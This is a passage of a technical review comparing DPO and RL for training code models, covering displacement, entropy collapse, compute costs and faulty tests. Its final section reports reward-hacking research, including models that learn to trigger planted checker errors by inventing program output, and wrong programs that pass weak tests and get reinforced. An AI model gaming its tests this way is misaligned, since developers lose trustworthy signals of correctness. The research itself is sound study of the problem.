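Pushing down the rare token D nearly halves the probability of B and C, although neither was rejected. If B began the chosen program, the upward push on it would have to overcome this loss. Pushing down the likely token A instead spreads probability over the alternatives. This is one reason to train DPO on the policy's own recent samples, since the rejected programs among them are less likely to consist of rare tokens.

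Ren and Sutherland trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on chat data with offline DPO. Over eight epochs, nearly every response they tracked became less likely, but the average log-probability of the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63. This shift may explain why models sometimes repeat themselves after long DPO training.

Yin, Ni and Yang (2026), in *Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation*, found the same pattern on code. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 2,500 pairs, and tracked the probabilities of 500 chosen programs, the rejected programs and variants of both. During DPO, all of these programs became less likely, while the model's top choices became more likely. The rejected programs and their close variants fell most. Running SFT before DPO didn't prevent the fall. Under SFT alone, the chosen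 programs became steadily more likely.

These measurements show that displacement happens on code, but not how harmful it is. A task usually has many correct solutions, so the pass rate can rise even as the probability of one exact solution falls. Miao and colleagues' models, for example, scored higher on every benchmark after DPO. A developer who sees chosen programs becoming less likely should sample new programs from the model and test them before concluding that training has gone wrong.

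### Ways to limit displacement

Filtering the pairs worked best in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. They kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the problem returned when they kept more. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also raised the refusal rate, but by less. Filtering this strictly could leave too few pairs to train on for code, where hard tasks already yield few.

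Ren and Sutherland suggest running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely at first, so when DPO lowers their probability, other responses lose less probability. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model's win rate against a model trained only on the chosen responses during SFT was 47% before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO.

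Yin and colleagues combine the SFT and DPO losses in adaptive preference optimisation (APO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here α is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to a program's tokens. When α is 0.5, the DPO and SFT losses have equal weight. When it is 0.95, DPO has 95% of the weight, and if the program becomes less likely, weight shifts back to SFT. Two other proposals change the optimisation itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) modifies the update to counter squeezing, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation.

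A repair may not be needed when samples are refreshed often. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from adding a likelihood term to online or semi-online DPO on mathematics, because the chosen responses didn't become much less likely. Using the model's own samples isn't enough by itself, however. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs also came from the model they trained, but they were fixed before training and often contrasted two responses of the same kind. A pair labelled by tests always contains one passing and one failing response, which should help even when the texts are similar.

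RL can have the same problem, since GRPO also lowers the probability of failing programs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO and derives a score that can flag harmful tokens before an update. GRPO usually trains on recent samples, so squeezing should be milder than in offline DPO.

### Can RL make the same mistake?

Xu and colleagues give an example with three answers in which DPO can favour answer 3, although it appears in no preference pair. They meant it to show a danger that PPO avoids. Yin and colleagues use a version of the example with a different reference model.

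| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, Xu and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with the lowest DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reference model, Yin and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A policy with the lowest DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

PPO avoids answer 3 in the original example only because the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero, which makes the KL penalty for producing it infinite. Real language models give every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability.

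In Yin and colleagues' version, the penalty is finite, and RL with a learned reward model can reach the same bad policy. No comparison in the training data includes answer 3, so the data don't determine its reward. If the reward model scores answer 3 higher than answer 1 by 0.875β, the best policy under the shared objective gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, as in the table. With β = 0.1, that is an error of less than 0.09. More generally, when the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the best policy for some reward model that fits the comparisons equally well.

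The KL penalty can still make large errors less likely in practice. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, using eight artificial prompts with eight possible responses each. For one response that was missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also scored missing responses too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

Testing newly sampled programs removes the problem in a different way. If answer 3 is a wrong program and the policy gives it a probability of 0.5, a group of eight samples will almost certainly include it. When it fails the tests, the update makes it less likely, as long as another program in the group passes. A wrong program with a probability of 0.001 would appear in fewer than 1% of groups, but it would do little harm while it stayed that rare, and it would be sampled more often if its probability rose. Online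 DPO with tests corrects the error in the same way. This protection depends on the tests being right.

### Entropy collapse

In RL, models most often lose abilities through entropy collapse. Entropy is highest when many next tokens are equally likely and zero when the model always picks the same one. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of 0.06. As entropy falls, the programs in a group become more alike, so fewer groups contain both passing and failing programs, and the policy finds fewer new solutions to learn from.

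*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. The policy samples its likely tokens most often, and when those samples succeed, training makes those tokens even more likely. In the study, models with more severe collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. The paper proposes adjusting the weight of positive-advantage tokens during training. Sampling at a higher temperature is simpler, but according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), it only delays the collapse.

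DPO has the same problem when it trains online. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy fall sharply under GRPO, online DPO and semi-online DPO. They saw no fall under offline DPO, but they could have missed one because they measured entropy on its stored samples. Adding a reward for entropy to the DPO loss didn't reliably keep entropy stable. Entropy fell less in chat training, perhaps because a reward model's scores can reflect gradual improvements.

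Lower entropy isn't always bad. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) added a setting to the DPO loss that controls entropy directly. On HumanEval, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.8% with ordinary DPO, 30.7% with slightly lower entropy and 27.8% with much lower entropy. The best setting solved only about three more problems than ordinary DPO, and the model was trained on general preference data, but the result fits the idea that slightly lower entropy helps when a model gets a single attempt.

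### Does RL narrow what a model can solve?

Yue and colleagues argue that RL mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared models before and after RL with up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The RL models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models solved more when given many. In one run on mathematics, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

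On code too, the problems that the RL models solved were nearly a subset of those the original models could solve. One comparison evaluated CodeR1-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by RL on 12,000 programming problems, on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Another evaluated the 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder on LiveCodeBench. Code is good evidence here because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guesswork, whereas faulty reasoning in mathematics can still produce the right answer.

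*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the crossing to polarisation, in which RL pushes the pass rate towards 100% on some tasks and towards zero on others. The average pass@1 can then rise while pass@k falls, as in the earlier two-task example.

Entropy collapse accounts for only part of this. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, it still solved fewer problems than the original when both were given many attempts. Although a KL penalty is supposed to preserve variety, adding a small one left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

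Later work disputes the conclusion more than the measurements. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that RL made some previously unsolved ones solvable. The average hid this gain because continued training on problems the model could already solve made it unable to solve others. Training only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still holds that ordinary RL mainly reweights what the model can already do, but agrees that easy and hard problems need different treatment. Sharpening helps on easy problems, while those at the edge of the model's ability need variety. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) notes a further claim that sufficiently long RL training keeps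 the trained model ahead of the original even with many attempts.

Xu and colleagues' tuned PPO raised pass@1000 on CodeContests, which also suggests that the narrowing is avoidable. RL can therefore exceed the original model's pass@256, though many RL recipes end up below it.

How much this matters depends on how people use the model. An assistant that offers one program benefits from higher pass@1 even if pass@256 falls, but a system that writes hundreds of programs and runs tests to choose one could get worse. The dispute has centred on RL, but entropy falls under online DPO too, so DPO may have the same problem.

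Some of the narrowing can happen before either method starts. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) point out that SFT keeps raising the probability of solutions the model already writes easily, which lowers the probability of others. Their version skips the examples whose loss has fallen most since the start of training. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, this lowered pass@1 on MBPP+ from 53.0% to 51.4% but raised pass@16 from 74.7% to 78.8%. Across mathematics and coding tasks, starting GRPO from such models improved the final pass@1 by up to 3.9 points.

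### Losing skills outside the training tasks

A model can also lose abilities that its training data don't exercise. When Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train a model on chat alone, its score on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained on mathematics first and then on chat, the score still fell to 33.3%. Mixing both kinds of task in each batch gave 57.3%, nearly as good as the 58.7% from mathematics alone, and also improved the model's chat scores. They didn't repeat this experiment with GRPO, so it doesn't show whether DPO or GRPO causes more forgetting. The results do suggest that keeping some tasks with checkable answers in the training mix can help developers improve chat without damaging tested skills.

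## What does each method cost to run?

Offline DPO usually takes much less compute than RL, mainly because it generates far fewer programs. The difference in memory is smaller than it used to be, since GRPO with a test-based reward needs no more networks than DPO.

### Networks in memory

*Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists the four networks of standard PPO: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model. Tests can replace the reward model, GRPO drops the value network, and a recipe with no KL penalty drops the reference model too.

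DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. If the preference pairs and the reference model stay fixed, the developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and remove the reference model before training.

The figures in the table are for networks with 7 billion parameters each. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes of memory. A parameter being trained takes about 18: 2 for the parameter itself, 4 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser state.

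| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with stored reference scores | Policy | None | 126 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 140 GB |
| GRPO, test reward, no KL penalty | Policy | None | 126 GB |
| GRPO, test reward | Policy | Reference | 140 GB |
| PPO, test reward | Policy, value | Reference | 266 GB |
| PPO, reward model | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 280 GB |

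Replacing PPO with GRPO under a test reward therefore reduces total memory by 47%, which agrees with the estimate of "close to half" in *What Broke & Why*. The totals leave out any separate copy of the policy for generating programs, and the intermediate results that training stores for each program. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that DPO needs less memory for intermediate results because it trains on only two responses per task. GRPO can reduce this memory use by processing a group a few programs at a time and adding up the gradients.

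Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces all these figures. It freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them, so the optimiser stores far less data. Switching off the added matrices recovers the starting model, which can serve as the reference without a second copy. Wu and colleagues used LoRA to train their 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU with 80 GB of memory.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta chose DPO over PPO for its Llama 3 models because DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. The largest of these models has 405 billion parameters. By the byte counts above, training it using PPO with a reward model of the same size would take about 16 TB of memory, or some 200 GPUs with 80 GB each, and DPO would take half that. Meta was training on human preferences, though, so its choice is only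 weak evidence of how DPO compares with GRPO using a test reward.

### An estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model

For a model with $N$ parameters, generating a token takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations, and training on one takes about $6N$. Scoring a token with the reference model takes another $2N$. For a model with 7 billion parameters, generating a token therefore takes about 14 billion operations, and training on one takes about 42 billion.

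The estimate compares three runs on 12,000 programming tasks, the number used for CodeR1-Zero. It assumes that every program has 1,000 tokens and that half of all groups of eight programs contain both passing and failing ones.

- **Offline DPO** generates eight programs per task once, and trains once on a single pair from each mixed group.
- **GRPO** runs for 400 steps, with 256 tasks per step and eight programs per task. Swapnil, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Skip What You Can Predict*, used these settings to train models on mathematics. The run has no KL penalty and trains on every program.
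- **Online DPO** generates as many programs as GRPO but trains on one pair from each mixed group.

| | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 96,000 | 819,200 | 819,200 |
| Programs trained on | 12,000 | 102,400 | 819,200 |
| Operations to generate (10¹⁸) | 1.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Operations to score with the reference model (10¹⁸) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Operations to train (10¹⁸) | 0.5 | 4.3 | 34.4 |
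| Total (10¹⁸) | 2.0 | 17.2 | 45.9 |

By this count, GRPO needs 23 times as many operations as offline DPO, and three quarters of GRPO's operations go to training. But operation counts are a poor guide to time. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues timed GRPO on code with a 14-billion-parameter model and 32 GPUs. Generation took 66% of the time, running tests took 13%, and training took only 21%.

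Combining these shares with the operation counts gives rough GPU-hours. An H100, a common GPU for this work, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that, the GRPO run needs 24 GPU-hours for training, and the hours for the other stages follow from Gao and colleagues' shares. During the hours counted for tests, the GPUs are idle while ordinary processors run the programs.

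| GPU-hours | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating programs | 9 | 76 | 76 |
| Running tests | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Training, including reference scores | 0.5 | 4 | 24 |
| Total | 11 | 95 | 115 |

The number of programs generated and tested affects GPU time much more than the choice of loss does. Offline DPO uses about 104 fewer GPU-hours than GRPO, and 80 of those are saved by generating and testing fewer programs. Online DPO loses most of that saving, using 83% as many GPU-hours as GRPO. A GRPO run that stopped after 47 steps would generate about 96,000 programs and use around 13 GPU-hours, hardly more than offline DPO.

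### Why generation takes so long

In the estimate, generation takes about nine times as long per operation as training. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory. At 2 bytes each, 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so reading them takes 4.2 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token would take 0.014 milliseconds at full speed.

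Generating many programs together helps because the GPU can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. But it must also store and read intermediate results for every earlier token of every program, which limits how many programs it can generate at once. Training avoids the problem because the whole program already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens together.

Some programs also take longer to generate than others. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, three quarters of responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the limit of 16,000. If one GPU finishes its last response after 1,000 tokens and another generates 16,000, the first is idle for about 94% of the round. Ordinary GRPO waits for the slowest response at every step, 400 times in the estimate. Offline DPO waits only once, so it probably takes less than the 11 GPU-hours in the table.

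### Reported training times

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained the same models with SFT, DPO and GRPO. They estimate that three passes through the data with LoRA took 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 hours for DPO on one H100. GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or 160 to 320 GPU-hours. These times are only a rough guide for code, because the task was to extract matching, conflicting and unique statements from pairs of texts such as news articles.

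DPO took 3.0 times as long as SFT, close to the 2.7 times predicted from operation counts. It trains on two responses instead of one and scores both with the reference model, so it needs $16N$ operations per token position, against $6N$ for SFT. GRPO took 5 to 10 times as long as DPO, but the DPO figure covers only training. The chosen responses came from the dataset, and a model with 1 billion parameters did most of the work of producing the rejected ones.

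GRPO cost more than DPO and produced better results, but SFT was both the cheapest and the most accurate method. SFT had an advantage here because every training example came with a correct answer.

Small experiments can cost little, as Wu and colleagues' run on stored human programs did. Other published runs for coding models can be far larger. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder with RL on 24,000 programming problems. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent trained with RL on 4,500 tasks from real software repositories.

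| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 14 billion | 32 H100s | 2.5 weeks | About 13,400 |
| DeepSWE | 32 billion | 64 H100s | 6 days | About 9,200 |
| Wu and colleagues, with LoRA | 7 billion | 1 A100 | Under 30 hours | Under 30 |

DeepCoder used over 100 times as much compute as the GRPO run in the estimate. Its model is twice as large, but its longer responses probably explain more of the difference. DeepCoder generates reasoning before it writes a program, and its developers extended the context limit to 32,000 tokens during training. Assuming a 14-billion-parameter model and an average of 10,000 tokens per response would raise the estimate 20-fold to about 2,300 GPU-hours, even without the extra computation that long texts require.

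Each DeepSWE attempt used even more compute. Together AI reports 512 attempts per step and a large gain after 200 steps. If the whole run lasted 200 steps, each attempt took more than five GPU-minutes, compared with half a GPU-second in the estimate. An agent may read files, run commands and edit code many times before its work is ready to test.

Newer recipes don't always need more hardware. Sancaktar and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on 32 H100s, including those with a 32-billion-parameter model. A recipe from Infini-AI-Lab uses eight GPUs to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 1,200 steps. Four of the GPUs generate programs, and the other four train the model.

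### The cost of running tests

Tests run mostly on ordinary processors, which are cheaper than GPUs, but slow tests can leave GPUs idle. *Code-R1*, an open project for RL on code, reports running only about 20 Python programs per second in Docker containers, a common kind of sandbox, on 192 processor cores. At that rate, testing the 96,000 programs for offline DPO would take 80 minutes, and testing the 819,200 for GRPO would take more than 11 hours. Generation and training for GRPO take an estimated 12.5 hours on eight GPUs, so the tests would nearly double the length of the run unless they overlapped with other work.

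Gao and colleagues' system tests each program as soon as it is finished, while the GPUs are still generating others. It also adjusts the time limit for each sandbox. They attribute an average speed-up of 23.9% to this part of the system.

Tests for whole repositories are harder to run at scale. Each DeepSWE training step started 512 containers at once, and running several experiments in parallel raised the number to thousands, which crashed Docker. The developers moved to Kubernetes, which spreads containers over many machines, and their cluster could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores. They also stopped tests after 5 minutes, although the official evaluation allows 30. This saves time, but a correct solution earns no reward if its tests take longer than 5 minutes.

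DPO needs the same sandbox if tests label its pairs, but offline DPO uses it only once.

### Generating while training

The simplest way to keep GPUs busy is to keep generating programs during the policy update. In DeepCoder's pipeline, the policy trains on one batch while the generator writes the next, so the programs it trains on are one step old. Luo and colleagues report that their system optimisations made training up to twice as fast. Fully asynchronous systems let programs lag by many steps.

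The usual objection to asynchronous training is that old samples make it less accurate. Gao and colleagues say many developers avoid it for this reason. *HetRL* (2025) cites the same drawback, along with the memory needed for a second copy of the policy.

Gao and colleagues keep samples current but reorganise how they are generated. To get eight programs for each of 128 tasks, their system starts ten programs for each of 160 tasks. It keeps the first eight programs to finish for each task and the first 128 tasks to reach eight. The remaining tasks wait for a separate round reserved for long responses. Training was 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as with veRL, a widely used RL system, and accuracy curves were nearly identical. The method favours short programs because it discards the two slowest for each task, so the result may not hold when correct solutions tend to be longer than wrong ones.

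Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, argue that samples needn't be current if the loss suits old ones. Their method, OAPL, starts from the same formula for the best policy as DPO, but uses the generator as the reference model. DPO removes the awkward constant $Z(x)$ by comparing two programs. OAPL estimates it from a group of $G$ programs:

$$\hat V(x) = \beta \log \left( \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta} \right)$$

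The loss for each program is then

$$\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_i \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y_i) - \hat V(x)\big) \right)^2$$

where $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the generator. Suppose two of eight programs pass, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1. Then $\hat V$ is 0.36, so the target for a passing program is 0.64 and the target for a failing one is −0.36. The policy should make each passing program 1.9 times as likely as it was under the generator, and each failing one 0.7 times as likely. Once it reaches these targets, further updates on the same programs have no effect, whereas a plain policy gradient would keep pushing.

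On LiveCodeBench, OAPL matched DeepCoder with about a third as many generated responses, even though the generator was up to 400 updates behind the model being trained. Ritter and colleagues compared their model with the released DeepCoder, so other differences in how the two were trained may explain part of the reduction. Lanchantin and colleagues similarly found that semi-online DPO, which updates the generator only periodically, matched online DPO on mathematics.

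Refreshing the generator less often speeds up generation without reducing the number of programs. With a refresh every 100 updates, the GRPO-sized run in the estimate could generate 204,800 programs at a time and would wait for the slowest response in a batch 4 times instead of 400.

### Skipping uninformative tasks

In the estimate, the samples in half of the groups either all pass or all fail, so half of the generated samples contribute nothing to the update. DAPO discards these groups only after generating and testing them. It would have to generate about 512 groups to fill a batch with 256 that contain both passing and failing samples.

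Predicting which tasks will give mixed results saves more compute. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) filters out tasks before the policy writes any programs for them. With perfect predictions, the GRPO run in the estimate would get the same number of useful groups in about 58 GPU-hours instead of 115, plus the time needed to make the predictions. Real predictions will be less accurate, and they go out of date as the policy improves, because a task it always fails at step 10 may be worth attempting at step 300.

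## What happens when the tests are wrong or can be gamed?

Tests can pass an incorrect program, which is called a false pass, or fail a correct one, which is called a false fail. Program B in the odd-numbers task fails only the third of the three tests, so it would be a false pass if only the first two were used. A test with the wrong expected answer can cause a false fail. Program A correctly returns 0 for the list [2, 1], but it would fail a test that expected 2.

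### How often tests mislabel programs

Small test suites let many wrong programs through. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports that pass@k fell by up to 28.9% when EvalPlus expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold in 2023. On MBPP, 15.3% of a base model's programs passed the original tests but failed extended ones. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong, so the extended tests also rejected correct programs.

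Repository tasks have the same problem, in training sets as well as benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of more than 2,000 tasks for training coding agents. Two language models compared every check in the tests with the task description. If either model suspected a check was unfair, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the description and ran the tests on it. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable.

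By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. In about half of these cases, the test checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. Others required an exact string, an arbitrary design choice or an interface that the description never specified. The 55% figure may be somewhat high, because when two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspect checks by hand, they agreed that the required detail could not be inferred in 33 of them.

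False passes were also common. On the tasks kept after the audit, at least 26% of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong, and there was no consensus among the models that another 37% were right. The 26% includes only patches that the auditors showed, by running code, to have broken existing behaviour, so it excludes incomplete fixes.

### One false pass in DPO and in RL

Suppose the odd-numbers task has only its first two tests, and the policy writes eight programs. Two are correct, one is program B, and the other five fail, so the tests accept three programs.

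Offline DPO with random pairing has a one-in-three chance of choosing B, a wrong program that passes the tests, as the preferred answer. The pair then contains two wrong programs, though training on it may still teach something useful if the rejected one is worse. A correct program ends up on the rejected side only if the tests wrongly fail it. If they pass B and fail A, which is correct, the pair can be backwards. In both cases the bad pair stays in the dataset, but its weight in the gradient shrinks as the implicit reward margin between the two programs grows.

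In GRPO, all three accepted programs get an advantage of +1.29 and the others get −0.77. The update reinforces B as strongly as the correct programs, so B is likely to appear more often in later groups, where it will pass the tests again. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model of GRPO that one correct solution eventually crowds out the others, usually the one that was most likely at the start. Because B passes the tests just as a correct program does, the same argument implies that B could crowd out the correct programs if it was the most likely at the start.

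RL is also more likely than offline DPO to sample a program that exploits a gap in the tests, because it samples more programs. In the earlier cost estimate, offline DPO tested 96,000 programs and GRPO tested 819,200. If one program in 500,000 exploited a gap, offline DPO would have a 17% chance of sampling at least one, and GRPO an 81% chance. Online DPO would have the same chance as GRPO, because it samples and tests as many programs.

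This contrast is inferred mostly from how the methods work. The experiments below test parts of it, but most of them study only one method.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues summarise the quality of a set of tests in one number:

$$J = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right program}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong program})$$

Tests that accept 80% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones have a $J$ of 0.5. On average, a right program then earns 0.5 more reward than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under perfect tests. If errors are random, learning should be slower but still go in the right direction as long as $J$ is positive. When $J$ is zero, right and wrong programs earn the same reward on average, and when it is negative, wrong programs earn more.

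Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and accuracy rose or fell as the sign of $J$ predicted. The kind of error also mattered. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy was 20.8% with correct rewards, while at a $J$ of 0.3 it was 16.0% when most errors were false fails and 14.6% when most were false passes.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured the effect of wrong test results over a range of error rates. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP with GRPO, and reversed the test results for a whole group of sampled solutions with a fixed probability. Comparable evidence for DPO comes from text tasks. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports win rates against another model's plans, and *Towards Robust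 Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports how often a DPO model ranks two chatbot replies correctly.

| Labels reversed | GRPO on code, test score | DPO on plans, win rate (%) | DPO on dialogue, ranking accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 | – | 63.6 |
| 10% | 89.4 | 83.0 | – |
| 20% | 89.6 | 81.5 | – |
| 30% | 88.0 | 79.6 | – |
| 40% | 81.7 | – | 55.2 |
| 50% | 59.9 | – | – |

The test score is the average percentage of tests passed, with a small penalty for responses that contain no code block. It was 48.7 before training, so GRPO kept about 80% of its gain with 40% of labels reversed. Even with 50% reversed, where $J$ is zero, the score rose by 11 points because the model still learned from the penalty to produce a code block.

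When 40% of labels were reversed, the DPO model on dialogue lost about three fifths of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. The tasks and scores are too different to compare this with GRPO's loss, which looks smaller. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a task came up, so mistakes tended to average out, whereas a reversed label in a fixed DPO dataset stays reversed. Real tests also repeat their mistakes. A suite with a missing case accepts program B every time, so the GRPO column probably overstates how robust RL would be with faulty tests.

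Reversing the results of whole groups is also a mild error. If all the programs in a group fail, their rewards are still equal after the reversal, and the policy learns nothing from them. Reversing the results of single programs turns some of these failures into the group's only passes, which then get large positive advantages. With 16 programs per group and 10% of programs reversed, this would happen in 81% of the groups in which every program fails. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, reversing 10% of single programs lowered the best score to 86.4, compared with 89.1 for reversing whole groups over the same training length.

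Both methods have corrections for random errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two error rates and rescales the rewards to make up for the weakened signal, which improved results on code by up to 1.5 points. For DPO, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose labels look unreliable, and in simulations its estimates had much smaller errors than those of plain DPO. This advantage was smaller when label errors depended on features of the responses than when they were random.

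### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

An error is more dangerous if the policy can trigger it at will. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems and used it to train models with a variant of GRPO. In one run the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", and in another any response containing "python".

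When the trigger was "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, but its arithmetic was still mostly sound. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write code-like text and invent the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would receive under a correct checker. If this average is positive, the trigger tends to appear in good responses and training stalls. If it is negative and the trigger is common from the start, training collapses.

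The initial error rate did not reliably predict how much harm a faulty checker did. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. A version that accepted errors on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but gave worse results because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

Deliberately marking correct answers as wrong did much less harm. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

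It is less clear whether ordinary gaps in tests act like planted triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run on MBPP in which weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the false passes didn't become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on SWE-Gym, stronger tests rejected about 19% of the patches that had passed, and this share stayed level throughout training. A likely reason is that a planted trigger such as the word "python" works on every problem, while a missing test case lets through only one particular wrong program for one task.

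However, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that including problems with weak tests in RL for code made training settle early on a worse policy or collapse. Problems whose tests were wrong or unverified also harmed training. Ordinary test errors can therefore harm RL, but the three experiments disagree on whether false passes lead to more false passes.

### Why unsolved tasks may be mislabelled

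False fails are most common on the tasks that look hardest. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the tasks a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. When they added the missing requirement to the description, the model solved the repaired tasks 2.1 more times out of eight on average. One task went from zero successes to seven after they added a single sentence.

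The faulty tasks that the model never solved had little effect on GRPO, which learns only from groups with mixed rewards. They made up 11% of all the groups in training but under 1% of the mixed ones. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved had more effect because they made up nearly 20% of the mixed groups.

In one such task, the model had to add a warning that a feature would be removed, but the description didn't give the wording. The hidden test required the exact sentence from the original fix. All eight patches in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only that test, so the update favoured the two passing patches over these four solely because of the warning's wording.

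In offline DPO, an unfair test that rejects every attempt does no harm unless the developer uses a reference solution as the chosen program, as Xu and colleagues did. A correct attempt could then become the rejected program. KTO carries a similar risk because it would treat every wrongly rejected attempt as a bad example.

### Does cleaning the tests help?

Zhang and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on different sets of 512 tasks, three times per set. The table shows average pass@1 in per cent on tasks from repositories outside the training data.

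| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests against false passes | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than those trained on the original tasks, although the two sets were the same size and about equally difficult. Replacing only the never-solved tasks, a common shortcut, gave no consistent gain because it left in the faulty tasks that produce mixed rewards. The differences are modest, and on each benchmark the scores of individual runs on the two sets overlapped.

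Adding tests to catch false passes made no detectable difference. The added tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false passes. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the benchmarks couldn't show whether the model had learned to write fewer such patches.

Adding tests can create new errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a problem where generated tests cut the false-pass rate from 20.3% to 3.0%, but reduced the share of correct solutions accepted from 100% to 80.5%. If the false-pass rate is the share of wrong programs accepted, $J$ falls slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78. The added tests may still be worthwhile, since false passes seem to do more harm than false rejections at the same $J$. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak suites were defective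 and rejected the reference fix.

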